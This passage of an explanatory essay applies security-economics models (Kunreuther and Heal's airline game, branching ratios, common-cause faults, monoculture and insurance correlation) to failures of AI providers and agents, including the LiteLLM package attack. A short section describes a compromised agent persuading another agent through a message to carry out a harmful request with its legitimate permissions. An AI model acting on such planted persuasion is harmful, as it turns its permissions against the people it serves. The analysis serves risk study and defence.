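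Even here, the game's assumption that firms know all their links is false. Other tools for building AI applications can install LiteLLM automatically, so a firm could receive the bad code without having chosen the library.

Whether other firms' carelessness raises or lowers a firm's incentive to protect itself depends on the protection it chooses. Applications that requested a fixed, older version of LiteLLM did not receive the malicious code. Requesting a fixed version therefore works like a vaccine and is more useful when others are careless. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that ignores any version less than, say, three days old. Part of its benefit comes from people who install new versions sooner and report problems. PyPI received 13 user reports about the malicious LiteLLM versions, the first 79 minutes after the upload. If everybody waited three days, fewer users would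 encounter a malicious version early, although researchers who scan new uploads would still catch some.

A developer who guards the right to publish a package is more like the airline that screens its own passengers' bags. This protects everyone who installs the package, but not the developer, who is still exposed to bad code in other people's packages. PyPI advises developers to replace long-lived upload keys with Trusted Publishers, which uses short-lived keys, and both LiteLLM and telnyx adopted it after the attack. Most firms that use AI publish no packages, so this kind of contagion spreads mainly through the minority that do and through firms like Mercor that hold other companies' data.

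### Agents that act on one another's messages

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as sending a message, changing a file or making a payment. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes two ways in which one agent's failure can affect another. Agents may respond to their peers' actions, as traders do when they follow a crowd. An agent may also receive a persuasive message from a compromised peer and use its own legitimate permissions to carry out a harmful request, without anyone having to break into its computer.

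Nagaraj and Lee model the crowd effect by supposing that each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own. The group's average harm is then 1/(1 − λ) times what it would be if the agents ignored one another. If λ is 0.2 in calm conditions and 0.6 in a crisis, the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 2.5 for the whole group at once, even if every agent runs on a different model. Buying from different providers would not prevent this. But nobody has tested whether agents rely on each other more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call that assumption a conjecture.

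In a laboratory experiment, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a trading task that economists had earlier given to financial professionals. Each participant received a private signal and could see what others had done. The models followed their own signal 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans. They followed the crowd against their own signal in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the humans. Models explicitly instructed to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, but still passed up most such chances. An operator's instructions can therefore change how strongly others' decisions influence a model.

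There is less evidence on persuasion. When Hansen and Lee labelled good news red and bad news green, without changing the stated probabilities, about a quarter of the models' decisions became plain errors. Nagaraj and Lee take this as a sign that presentation can decide what an agent does. However, the misleading labels came from the experimenters rather than another agent, so the experiment shows a weakness that a compromised agent might exploit, but not a failure passing from one firm's agent to another's.

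### Demand that moves to a rival

If a failed provider's customers all turn to its competitors, they may overload those competitors' servers. There is evidence for each of these steps, but not for both in the same incident. *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (Digital Watch, 2025) reports that when ChatGPT failed on 10 June 2025, searches for the Chinese model DeepSeek rose by 109% and searches for Claude by 95%. These figures indicate interest in the rivals but don't measure the load on their servers.

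A rush of users can bring a provider down. OpenAI reported that a surge in sign-ups and logins overloaded an important database and made ChatGPT intermittently unavailable, and it listed automatic retries by customers' software as a contributing factor. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that a sudden influx of users may explain one of Claude's outages. Many of these users had left ChatGPT in a boycott over OpenAI's agreement with the US military, so a failure at OpenAI did not cause the influx. Mathrubhumi reports no verified evidence that traffic from Claude triggered ChatGPT's outage when both services failed in September 2026.

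How fast demand can move to another provider depends partly on developers' preparation. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* points out that an application built on one provider's API switches automatically only if its developers set this up in advance. Suppose two providers are the same size and each has room for 30% more traffic. When one fails, the other can handle a fifth of its traffic, but will fail too if half of it switches.

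When spare capacity is short, a firm's automatic switching protects it but harms its neighbours. Kunreuther and Heal discuss a similar case, the visible burglar alarm. A thief who picks one of ten identical houses at random robs each with a chance of one in ten. If one house displays an alarm, the thief avoids it, and the chance for each of the other nine rises to one in nine. Firms could therefore buy too much automatic switching, whereas the standard game predicts that they buy too little protection.

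### When an outbreak can become large

Whether one failure stays small depends on how many further parties each affected party passes it to, on average. Nagaraj and Lee call this number the branching ratio, β, and calculate it by multiplying the average number of links per party by the chance that a failure crosses a link. If each agent can send messages to ten others and a failure crosses one link in twenty, β is 0.5.

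β is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If β is 0.5, one initial failure causes on average half a failure at the next step, a quarter at the step after that, and so on, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. For any β below one, the average total is 1/(1 − β), which is 5 when β is 0.8 and 10 when β is 0.9, however many parties there are. If β is above one, each step is on average larger than the last, and an outbreak that survives its first few steps grows until there are few new parties left to reach.

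Nagaraj and Lee give the size of a large outbreak for a big group with links placed at random. The share of the group that it reaches, S, solves

S = 1 − e^(−βS).

If a share S of the group fails, an average of βS links would bring the failure to any given party. The chance that no link does, and the party escapes, is e^(−βS). Setting this equal to 1 − S gives an S of 31% when β is 1.2, 58% when it is 1.5 and 80% when it is 2. S is also the chance that a failure starting at a random party becomes a large outbreak. When β is 1.2, about seven failures in ten die out early, so a record of small incidents is poor evidence that β is below one.

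Reducing β helps most when it is near the threshold of one. A cut from 1.2 to 0.95 rules out large outbreaks, while an equal cut from 2 to 1.75 reduces their reach only from 80% to 71%. If β is 1.5 and just over a third of the parties, chosen at random, stop passing failures on, β falls below one, and even the parties that did nothing are protected from a large outbreak.

In real software networks, unlike random ones, a few packages have an enormous number of users, and a failure that reaches one of them spreads much further than one would expect from the average number of links. LiteLLM is one of these packages. Most of the people who installed it publish no packages and could not pass the failure on in the same way, but a single victim with another popular package could have started another wave. No one has published a count of how many of the stolen keys gave access to other packages,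 so β for this attack is unknown.

Dividing a group into isolated parts limits the damage from a failure that starts in one part. When β is 2 and the group has eight equal parts, a large outbreak reaches 10% of the whole group instead of 80%. As Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge, the limit disappears if the failure starts in every part at once. A malicious package can cause this kind of failure, because thousands of otherwise separate firms may install it within hours.

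The division also has to cover every route by which a failure can spread. Suppose the branching ratio is 0.8 through shared software and 0.4 through persuasive messages between agents. Neither ratio exceeds one, the threshold for large outbreaks, but their sum is 1.2. Adding them assumes that an agent persuaded into a harmful act can then spread the failure by both routes. If it can pass on only the message, large outbreaks remain impossible unless one of the two ratios exceeds one. Nagaraj and Lee think addition is usually right where agents share a workspace, since the harmful act may consist of writing something that other agents later read.

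### Underinvestment without a second equilibrium

In the standard game, a few firms might tip the rest into protecting themselves. Nagaraj and Lee reach a different conclusion in their underinvestment theorem. In their model, each firm chooses what share of its home risk to remove, and the cost rises with the square of that share. A firm's total risk is its remaining home risk plus a fraction t (the contagion strength) of the total risk of each firm that can pass a failure to it.

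Take two linked firms with a contagion strength of 0.5. If r₁ and r₂ are their remaining home risks, their total risks are

R₁ = r₁ + 0.5 R₂ and R₂ = r₂ + 0.5 R₁.

Solving the two equations gives R₁ = (4/3) r₁ + (2/3) r₂. When firm 1 removes one unit of home risk, its own total risk falls by 4/3, because it also avoids the part that would have passed to firm 2 and come back. Firm 2's total risk falls by 2/3, so the combined reduction is 2 units, but firm 1 counts only its own 4/3. With this cost rule, a firm invests in proportion to the benefit it counts, so private investment is two thirds of the optimum, provided that neither firm reaches full protection.

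For any two linked firms, the ratio is 1/(1 + t), which never falls below a half. Larger groups can do worse. If ten firms are all linked to one another at a strength of just 0.05, each invests about 57% of what would be best for the group.

Firm 2's choice does not appear in this calculation. If firm 2 is careless, firm 1 faces more risk, but firm 1's protection still removes 4/3 units of risk for every unit of home risk. Each firm therefore has a dominant strategy and there is only one equilibrium, so an assurance that the neighbour will protect itself does not change a firm's choice. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only cutting the links or imposing a minimum level of protection will close the gap, and that the minimum should be higher for firms that can pass failures to more firms.

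That conclusion is too strong for small groups whose members know each other, because a firm could also pay its neighbour to invest. It is more persuasive for a package like LiteLLM, which has far too many users for each to bargain with its developers. PyPI has imposed one minimum since the start of 2024, requiring two-factor authentication for anyone who publishes a package. This did not prevent the LiteLLM attack, which required only a stolen upload key.

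### Where the two models disagree

The disagreement about tipping depends on whether a second loss does further damage. Kunreuther and Heal assume that one loss is as bad as several. Nagaraj and Lee's formula adds the harm from every path. The two-airline example, with p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and L = 1000, shows the effect of changing this assumption alone. If losses add up, an unprotected firm with an unprotected neighbour expects to lose 100 + 200 = 300, instead of 280. If protection costs 95, the expected cost to one firm is as follows.

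| | The other firm protects | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm protects | 95 | 95 + 200 = 295 |
| This firm does not | 100 | 100 + 200 = 300 |

Protection now reduces a firm's expected loss by 100 in either column. At a price of 95, both firms buy it whatever they expect of each other, so the bad equilibrium disappears. At 150, neither buys it, although one firm's protection would save that firm 100 and its neighbour 200, a total of 300. As in the standard game, an assurance does not help at this price. A payment of a little over 50 from the neighbour would be enough to make the firm buy protection, and the neighbour would gain far more than it paid.

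So additive losses do not make underinvestment worse at every price. At prices between 80 and 100, every firm invests in protection if losses are additive, but firms face a coordination problem if they are not. Between 100 and 280, firms underinvest under either assumption.

With the same numbers, a second loss can also do half as much damage as the first, or more damage than the first.

| Extra damage from a second loss | Value of protection if the other firm has none | Prices at which the other firm's choice matters | What happens at those prices |
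|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 to 100 | Both protect or neither does |
| Half the first loss | 90 | 90 to 100 | Both protect or neither does |
| The same as the first loss | 100 | None | Not applicable |
| Twice the first loss | 120 | 100 to 120 | One protects and the other does not |

The case in the last row resembles vaccination. A firm that could survive one loss but not two has more reason to protect itself when its neighbour is careless, so persuading the neighbour to take care would weaken the firm's own incentive to do so.

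Tipping requires both once-only losses and protection that is all or nothing, or at least protection where each additional amount does not cost much more than the last. Suppose losses are once-only but the two airlines can buy any share s of full protection at a cost of 75 × s². An airline would then choose a share of 67% if its neighbour had full protection and 53% if it had none. Each airline's choice now depends on the other's, but the only equilibrium is for both to choose about 62%. Signing up with a second provider is roughly an all-or-nothing decision, while a firm can vary how much it checks a model's answers.

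### Which kind of loss a firm faces

The losses from small daily errors add up. If a firm's support tool wrongly refunds some customers because of the firm's own bad instructions, and others because of an error passed on by a supplier's agent, the firm pays for both. The additive model describes these losses well, so there is no reason to hope for tipping.

Heal and Kunreuther give bankruptcy and permanent removal from a professional register as examples of losses that can happen only once. They also describe Barings, a British merchant bank destroyed by a single trader in its Singapore branch. Once one division had ruined the bank, the other divisions' precautions were worth nothing. The same could be true of a company whose departments each run AI agents with access to its money.

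Stolen credentials fall in between. Once an attacker has a firm's credentials, stealing them again may add little damage. But after the firm has replaced them, as LiteLLM told affected users to do, another theft causes a new loss. A model of one afternoon might therefore reasonably count the loss only once, while a model of a year should probably add the losses up.

Even for a ruinous loss, the range of prices at which tipping can occur may be very narrow. If other firms have a 2% chance of ruining a firm in a year, the standard game's rule implies that their behaviour changes that firm's decision only when protection costs between 98% and 100% of pL. Outside that range, persuading a few leading firms to protect themselves would reduce everyone's risk but would not lead this firm to follow.

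## Modelling one fault that reaches every user at once

When a provider's servers fail, no user firm passes the failure to another, so q, the chance that a loss arrives from an unprotected neighbour, does not apply. A common-cause model instead uses r, the chance that the provider fails and all its users suffer at once. Kunreuther and Heal's airline example does not include such a fault. The calculations with r extend that example for illustration and are not theirs.

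### A fault that no user passes on

Suppose a provider fails with probability r = 0.1, and each user firm then loses L = 1000. A firm can prevent the whole loss by paying c for a private fallback, such as a second model on its own computers. Without the fallback it expects to lose rL = 100, so it should buy one if c is below 100.

A firm without a fallback faces the same expected loss of 100 whether all the provider's other users have fallbacks or none do. Unless a fallback costs exactly 100, there is only one equilibrium, so a few early buyers cannot tip the rest into buying. A firm that goes without a fallback also harms nobody else, so user firms do not underinvest, and their separate choices minimise their combined cost.

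Underinvestment in reliability may persist at the provider. Halving r would save each of a thousand users 50, or 50,000 in total, but no single user would pay for that. The provider also has its own reasons for spending more or less on reliability.

The fallback must also work when the provider fails. If it is unavailable in a share s of the provider's failures, it is worth r(1 − s)L, which is 90 when s is 0.1 and 50 when s is 0.5. Other firms' choices matter again if those firms can raise s, for example by all switching to the same backup service and overloading it.

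Competition can also lead shops to spend more on fallbacks than is in their joint interest. Suppose two shops use the same provider. If both go down, each loses 600. If only one goes down, it loses a further 400 in sales to its rival. A fallback still has an expected value of 100 to each shop, whether or not the rival has one. When the provider fails, a fallback saves a shop 600 and wins it 400 if the rival has none, and saves it 1000 if the rival has one. At a price of 80, both shops buy one, although each would have expected to lose only 60 if neither had. Each shop therefore pays 20 more than it would have expected to lose, but customers may be better off.

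### Adding a common fault to the two-firm game

Many firms face both kinds of risk. Take the two airlines again, with p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1000 and a screening cost of 95. Suppose both rely on the same navigation software, and with probability r = 0.1 a defect in it destroys a plane at each airline, whether or not they screen bags. As before, an airline can lose its plane only once.

The defect appears with probability r, and each airline then loses L whether or not it has screened. Otherwise, the airlines face the same risks as in the original game. Each expected loss is therefore rL plus (1 − r) = 0.9 times the old one. Screening still costs 95, because an airline pays for it whether or not the defect appears.

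- If both screen, each expects a cost of 95 + 100 = 195.
- If only one screens, it expects a cost of 95 + 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 375.
- The other airline, which does not screen, expects to lose 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190.
- If neither screens, each expects to lose 100 + 0.9 × 280 = 352.

| | The other firm protects | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm protects | 195 | 375 |
| This firm does not | 190 | 352 |

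Before subtracting its cost, screening is now worth 190 − 100 = 90 if the other airline screens and 352 − 280 = 72 if it does not. The general formula is

p(1 − r)(L − X),

where X is the expected loss that the other firms pass on to a firm that has protected itself. Here X is zero if the other airline screens and qL = 200 if it does not. Without the common fault, the two values were 100 and 80.

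At a price of 95, this small change turns the airlines' game from one with two equilibria into a prisoner's dilemma. Each airline now does better without screening, whatever the other does, so neither screens and each expects to lose 352. If both had screened, each would have paid 195. An assurance that the other will screen no longer helps, because each airline would still do better without screening.

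Screening is wasted whenever the software destroys the plane anyway, which happens one time in ten, so a screening price of 95 with the common fault has the same effect on the airlines' choices as a price of about 105.6 without it. The fault has different effects at other prices.

| Price of protection | Without the common fault | With the common fault |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Both protect | Both protect |
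| 75 | Both protect | Both protect or neither does |
| 95 | Both protect or neither does | Neither protects, though both would gain if both did |
| 150 | Neither protects, though both would gain if both did | The same |
| 260 | Neither protects, though both would gain if both did | Neither protects, and protection would cost more than it saved |

A common fault does not always rule out tipping. With ten unscreened airlines, the price below which one of them would screen falls from about 81.7 without the common fault to 73.5 with it. At a price of 75, which is between these thresholds, the fault creates a second equilibrium where there was only one. In the computer network, where one breach can reach everyone, the corresponding threshold falls from about 13.4 to 12.1.

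A fallback against the software defect can restore the good equilibrium. Suppose each airline can buy independent navigation software for 85. If both buy it and both screen, each pays 180 and expects no further loss. An airline that dropped only the screening would expect a cost of 185, one that dropped only the fallback 195, and one that dropped both 190, so neither has a reason to change. The bad equilibrium also remains, because if neither airline buys any protection, neither gains by starting alone. Each kind of protection makes the other more worthwhile, because preventing one disaster is worth more when the other is unlikely.

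These results assume that a firm can suffer a loss only once. Most provider outages interrupt a firm's work for some hours and leave it exposed to every other kind of loss. If the damage from the common fault simply adds to the damage from a bomb, r has no effect on the value of screening, which stays at 80 or 100. If a firm could survive one loss but not two, the common fault would make screening more valuable. The prisoner's dilemma at 95 therefore applies to provider failures that ruin a firm and is unlikely to arise from ordinary outages.

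### Why more users do not dilute the risk

A firm that pays only for its own losses has little reason to care whether its provider's failure hits anyone else. An insurer or a regulator has to consider all the firms together. A theorem by Nagaraj and Lee shows why this difference matters. In their model, each AI agent in a group suffers some harm independent of the others', and with probability r a common shock of average size M per agent hits them all. They measure how bad the average harm per agent is in the worst outcomes by its expected shortfall, which is the mean over, say, the worst 5% of outcomes.

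As the group grows, the agents' own harms average out, because some agents have a bad year while others have a good one. The shock does not average out, because all the agents suffer it in the same year. If μ is the mean of an agent's own harm and r is no more than 5%, the expected shortfall approaches

rM/0.05 + μ,

while the expected harm is only rM + μ.

Suppose r is 0.01 and the agents suffer no other harm. Out of a hundred equally likely years, one contains the shock. The worst 5% consists of that year and four harmless ones, so its average harm is 0.2M. The expected harm is 0.01M, a twentieth as much. Adding more agents changes neither figure.

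Shared and independent failures produce very different losses in bad years, even though each firm has a 1% chance of losing M in both cases. The table shows the average loss per firm in the worst 5% of years.

| Number of firms | Firms fail independently | One fault hits all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2M | 0.2M |
| 10 | 0.109M | 0.2M |
| 100 | 0.034M | 0.2M |
| 10,000 | 0.012M | 0.2M |

The first row shows the risk to a single user firm, which is the same in both cases, so the firm's own accounts don't show the difference that matters to a regulator.

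Nagaraj and Lee's example has a 3% chance of a shock and gives each agent a mean harm of 0.15M from other causes. The formula then gives an expected shortfall of 0.75M, and their simulation of 2,048 agents gave 0.752M. The expected harm is 0.18M. The simulation checks the algebra but is not evidence about real providers, because Nagaraj and Lee chose the probabilities for illustration.

They recommend that an organisation record which model each of its agents runs on, and that it not assume that having many agents makes it safer. Two agents on different models are safer than two otherwise identical agents on the same model, provided that the two models do not tend to fail together.

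### From Windows to insurance

Concern about shared flaws is much older than today's AI providers. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had created a monoculture, like a region that plants a single crop. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They wrote that spare machines defend well against random faults but poorly against an attack that can reach every machine with the same flaw. They recommended using more than one kind of computer and operating system. In the fallback calculation, a spare machine with the same flaw has an s close to one and adds almost no protection.

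Geer and colleagues supported their argument with examples rather than a formal model. Their main examples, the Nimda and Slammer worms, do not fit the pure common-cause case because the worms copied themselves from one computer to the next. They spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same weakness, so uniformity raised q. A firm that patched its machines also stopped them from infecting others, whereas a firm's fallback against a provider outage does not protect the provider's other users.

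Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consultancy @Stake because of the report, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). In March 2006 Microsoft announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make the system more resistant to worms and viruses, and Geer felt vindicated. Scrambling makes copies of a product differ, so an attack that works on one copy may fail on another. This reduces contagion between copies but would not help if they all depended on a server that failed.

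*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes correlated failures among the systems inside one firm from correlated failures across firms. The word "monoculture" blurs this distinction. An insider's attack, for example, may disable many of one firm's systems without affecting any other firm. In Böhme and Kataria's model, correlation inside a firm affects whether the firm wants insurance, while correlation across firms affects what the insurer must charge. They simulated the insurance market to find the conditions under which it could thrive, and made rough estimates of both correlations using data from honeynets, which are networks of decoy computers that record attacks.

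A provider's failure can be correlated across firms and also within one, since a firm may use the same model in many departments. Correlation across firms is expensive for the insurer. An insurer that covers 100 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing 1,000, expects to pay out 1,000 a year whether the failures are independent or common. In the worst 5% of years, it pays an average of about 3,400 if they are independent and 20,000 if they are common. It has to hold money ready for those years and charge for doing so. The difficulty is that all the claims arrive together, whereas in the airline game it was tracing the loss, which may be easy here.

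Later work has refined the categories more than it has measured the correlations. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) proposes a framework for actuaries that separates how a risk arrives from the target exposed to it. *Cyberinsurance pricing models* (2025), a review in the British Actuarial Journal, lists several mathematical treatments of correlation but calls the overall level of empirical support "egregiously low". The risk-analytics firm CyberCube estimates that insurers could reduce their cyber losses by up to 42% by spreading their business across regions, industries, client sizes and technologies (Insurance Times, 2025). This is an upper limit for all four combined, and the gain from a wider mix of technologies alone is not given separately.

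### Harm from sharing when nothing breaks

Geer's and Böhme's work concerns what happens when a shared system fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing can do harm even when the system works as intended. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, they have the same ranking, so the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. A human evaluator would have given that firm an independent opinion of the remaining candidates.

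Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the humans, that each firm does best to use whatever the other does, although both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The first condition is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is still better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate rival leaves better people behind.

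Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0, and human evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, while the algorithm does so 60% of the time. This example is not from the paper, but its errors follow the Mallows model, which Kleinberg and Raghavan use. In that model, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates in the wrong order. The average value of a firm's hire in this example is as follows.

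| | The other firm uses a human | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a human | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

The algorithm gives a better result in both columns, so both firms adopt it, and the average hire falls in value from 62.1 to 61.8. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here the harmful choice is to share a system, whereas in the airline game it was to go without protection. The loss is small and occurs only if the algorithm is slightly better than the humans. Once the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time, both firms gain by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows that such harm is possible, but not that it is common or large.

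*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms rely on the same advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting. It leaves several other models of monoculture to future work. Average welfare can also hide what happens to particular people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes a way to measure how often every firm rejects the same applicant. In preliminary work in *Generative AI Governance*, Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues adapted one older Meta model separately to eight firms' hiring records and found that the resulting models tended to reject the same suitable applicants.

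### The case for a well-protected shared system

One good provider may fail much less often than a thousand systems that firms run for themselves, and a single repair can restore service to everyone. When OpenAI removed its faulty routing rule in June 2025, its customers did not have to fix anything themselves. Geer and colleagues accepted part of this argument, writing that a society can concentrate trained people around its unique and valuable systems, while ordinary users' machines get far less attention from experts.

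Suppose that firms' own systems fail independently with probability 0.1, that a shared provider fails with probability 0.01, and that any failure costs a firm 1000. A firm that moves to the provider reduces its expected loss from 100 to 10. But if every firm in a very large group moves, the average loss per firm in the worst 5% of years rises from about 100 to 200. To prevent that rise, the provider would have to fail at most a twentieth as often as the firms' own systems, which here means a probability of 0.005 or less.

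Whether this should worry a regulator depends on whether failures do more damage when they happen together. If a thousand failures on one day do no more damage than a thousand spread over ten years, moving to the shared provider is an improvement. But if every bank stops making payments on the same day, customers cannot turn to another bank, and the total damage may be far larger than the sum of the banks' separate losses.

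A provider can also limit how many users a fault reaches. Nagaraj and Lee point out that releasing an update to some users first lowers the risk for the whole group. If 5% of users receive the update first and the provider catches the fault at that stage, the expected shortfall in the earlier example falls from 0.2M to 0.01M. The method works only for faults that someone notices during the trial.

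Deliberate attacks weaken the case for sharing. Nagaraj and Lee treat an accident, such as a bad update, as a common shock whose probability does not depend on the number of users. An attacker, though, gains more from breaking a system with more users. They accept that the shared system is usually the best defended and that an attack on it invites retaliation, so in their model an attack becomes worthwhile only above a certain number of users. Better defences raise that number. But strong defences and the threat of retaliation may do little to deter a hostile state, and past ordinary crime against softer targets is weak evidence of how often such a state would attack.

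Better protection lowers r, and faster repair lowers L. If r is 0.01 instead of 0.1, screening is worth 79.2 or 99 to an airline, and at a price of 95 the game has two equilibria again. The prisoner's dilemma occurs at that price only if r is above 5%, so a reliable enough provider removes it. The other results hold for any r. A private fallback is worth rL whatever other users do, so a few early buyers cannot tip the others into buying one, and additional users do not dilute the shock.

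### Telling a common cause from fast contagion

An analyst who keeps the airline game and sets q to 1, treating a provider's failure as contagion that spreads almost instantly, can end up giving firms bad advice. Screening would be worth 100 to an airline if the other screened and nothing if it did not. At any price below 100, the game would have two equilibria, and the obvious advice would be to persuade both firms to screen together. But if the only real danger is a provider fault with r = 0.1, two firms that follow this advice at a price of 95 would each pay 95 and still expect to lose 100.

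Counts of failures cannot always reveal the mistake. In the following example, two quite different mechanisms produce exactly the same record for two firms.

| | Contagion | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Each firm has a 10% chance of failing by itself, and a failure has a 50% chance of passing to the other | The provider has a 9.75% chance of failing, and each firm has a separate 5.26% chance of failing by itself |
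| Neither firm fails | 81% | 81% |
| Exactly one fails | 9% | 9% |
| Both fail | 10% | 10% |
| Firm 2's chance of failing | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Firm 2's chance of failing after firm 1 removes its own faults | 10% | 14.5% |

The mechanisms differ only in the last row, which shows whether firm 1's precautions help firm 2. Nagaraj and Lee warn that total figures alone are not enough to distinguish between a hidden common factor, contagion, and agents reacting to one another's behaviour. They recommend looking for changes in who can reach whom that are unrelated to the failures, such as a firm disconnecting from a business partner because a contract has ended.

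Incident records are more useful for telling contagion from a common fault if they give the time of each failure, the firm's provider and model version, and its links to other firms. Contagion should reach firms that are linked to a victim but use another provider, while a common fault should reach firms that share a provider but have no links to one another. These firms are the most informative, but business partners may often choose the same provider, which would leave few of them to compare. Differences within one provider's service can help instead. The 2025 misrouting bug affected a much larger share of Claude requests on some platforms than on others. The way each platform routed its traffic explains that gap, and links between user firms would not.

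Timing gives weaker evidence. Contagion usually starts with a few victims and speeds up as each infects others. Böhme and Kataria give the example of Mydoom, an email virus that infected an estimated million computers within five days. A provider outage can affect most of its victims in the first minute. But if a provider releases a faulty update in stages, the number of victims also rises over several days, even though none of them has infected another.

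The end of an incident can distinguish a shared fault from contagion better than its start. When a provider corrects a fault in its servers, new errors should stop for all its users at about the same time. After contagion, each victim may keep causing further failures until it cleans up its own systems. PyPI's removal of the malicious LiteLLM packages stopped new downloads, but any stolen key remained dangerous until its owner replaced it.

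Modelling the LiteLLM attack requires both r and q. An analyst would estimate r by counting the firms that received the package directly, and q from the later victims, whom the attackers reached through someone else's keys or data.

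## Modelling failures that are gradual or go unnoticed

In both the airline and common-cause models, a failure causes a fixed loss, L. But the loss from a gradual or silent fault depends on how long the fault lasts, which depends in turn on whether anyone is looking for it.

### Harm that builds up over time

A duration model replaces L with a rate of harm multiplied by time. Suppose that faults occur f times a year and that each costs a firm h a day. If a fault takes D days to detect and R more days to repair, the firm's expected yearly loss is

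f × h × (D + R).

Prevention lowers the fault frequency f, monitoring lowers the detection time D, and better engineering support lowers the repair time R. If a provider halves the number of faults, a monitor that shortens each fault is worth half as much, so a user firm may reasonably watch a more reliable provider less closely. Faster detection also helps little when repair is slow. If a 30-day fault takes 5 days to detect and 25 to repair, instant detection would remove only a sixth of the harm.

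Losses in this model are additive, so the once-only losses that made tipping possible among the airlines play no part in it.

The rate of harm can also change during a fault. Suppose a fault causes no losses at first, but its losses grow steadily to 10 a day by day 30. They total 150, the same as a constant 5 a day over the same period. Ending the growing fault after 15 days prevents 112.5 in losses, compared with 75 for the constant fault, because the worst days come last. But a growing fault is hard to see early. If a monitor detects faults only when losses reach 5 a day, this one causes 37.5 in losses before detection. A fault that grows half as fast causes more, 75, because it takes twice as long to reach that level.

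### One monitor for ten firms

Suppose the same fault costs ten user firms 5 a day each for 30 days. Each firm loses 150, and the group loses 1,500. A monitor costing 120 would halve the fault's duration for all of them. This would save the group 750 but the buyer only 75, so no firm buys it alone, although a contribution of 12 from each would pay for it. If each further monitor halved the remaining duration again, three would be best for the group and would end the fault in under four days, but firms acting alone would still buy none.

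Now suppose the fault does more harm, so that halving its duration is worth 200 to each firm, and that a second monitor adds nothing. The table shows what one firm gains compared with having no monitors.

| | Another firm has a monitor | No other firm has one |
|---|---|---|
| This firm buys one | 200 − 120 = 80 | 200 − 120 = 80 |
| This firm does not | 200 | 0 |

One monitor is enough, and each firm would rather another firm paid for it. There are ten equilibria in which one firm buys the monitor and the other nine benefit for free, but the firms have no obvious way to choose among them. If they cannot agree, each may decide at random whether to buy. In the equilibrium where all firms behave alike, each buys with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between buying and waiting. This requires a 120/200, or 60%, chance that none of the other nine firms buys.

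| Number of firms | Chance that a given firm buys | Chance that nobody buys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 57% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | 60% |

A single firm would certainly have bought the monitor, but ten firms that all want it will more often than not have no monitor. Cheng (2005) similarly argues in *Redundancy and Reliability* that when organisations assign several people to a task that any of them could do alone, the system can become less reliable because each person relies on the others.

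In Kunreuther and Heal's game, identical airlines all make the same choice because each one's protection makes protection more attractive to the others. A shared monitor works more like a vaccine, since it makes other monitors less valuable or worthless. Economists call such efforts substitutes. Identical firms can then make different choices, and tipping disappears. Persuading one large firm to monitor its provider would make everyone safer, but it would give the others a reason not to monitor.

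### The sum, the weakest and the best

Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) compared ways in which individual contributions can combine into something everyone shares. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applied the comparison to computer systems and illustrated it with the defence of a city. The city's safety depends on the builders' total effort if it relies on the strength of one wall, on the weakest builder's effort if attackers will come over the lowest point, and on the best single effort if there are several walls and only the highest counts.

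| Protection depends on | Who contributes in equilibrium | Example with AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The firm with the most to gain for each unit of cost; the others contribute nothing | User reports that add up until the provider can trace a fault |
| The weakest effort | Every firm, at a level no higher than the least interested firm wants, and possibly at zero | Keeping secret a password that several firms hold |
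| The best effort | One firm | A monitor whose findings everyone receives |

Baggage screening is closest to the weakest-effort case, because one airline's carelessness makes the others' care less worthwhile. The monitor belongs in the best-effort row. The distinction matters as the number of users grows. Varian shows that when security depends on the total effort of identical firms, the total they provide stays constant as their number grows, while the amount best for the group increases. When security depends on the weakest effort, any number of identical firms can reach the best outcome if they settle on the best equilibrium.

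In the total-effort and best-effort cases, reliability is the same or worse when firms decide in sequence than when they all decide at once, because a firm that moves first can decline to contribute and leave the job to someone else. A bank that announces it will not test its provider's model may push the work onto a smaller customer that values reliability less. The firm that gains most from the work is also not necessarily the one that can do it most cheaply. A provider can see traffic from all its customers and may be able to find many faults at a lower cost than any of them.

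### What happens after one firm finds a fault

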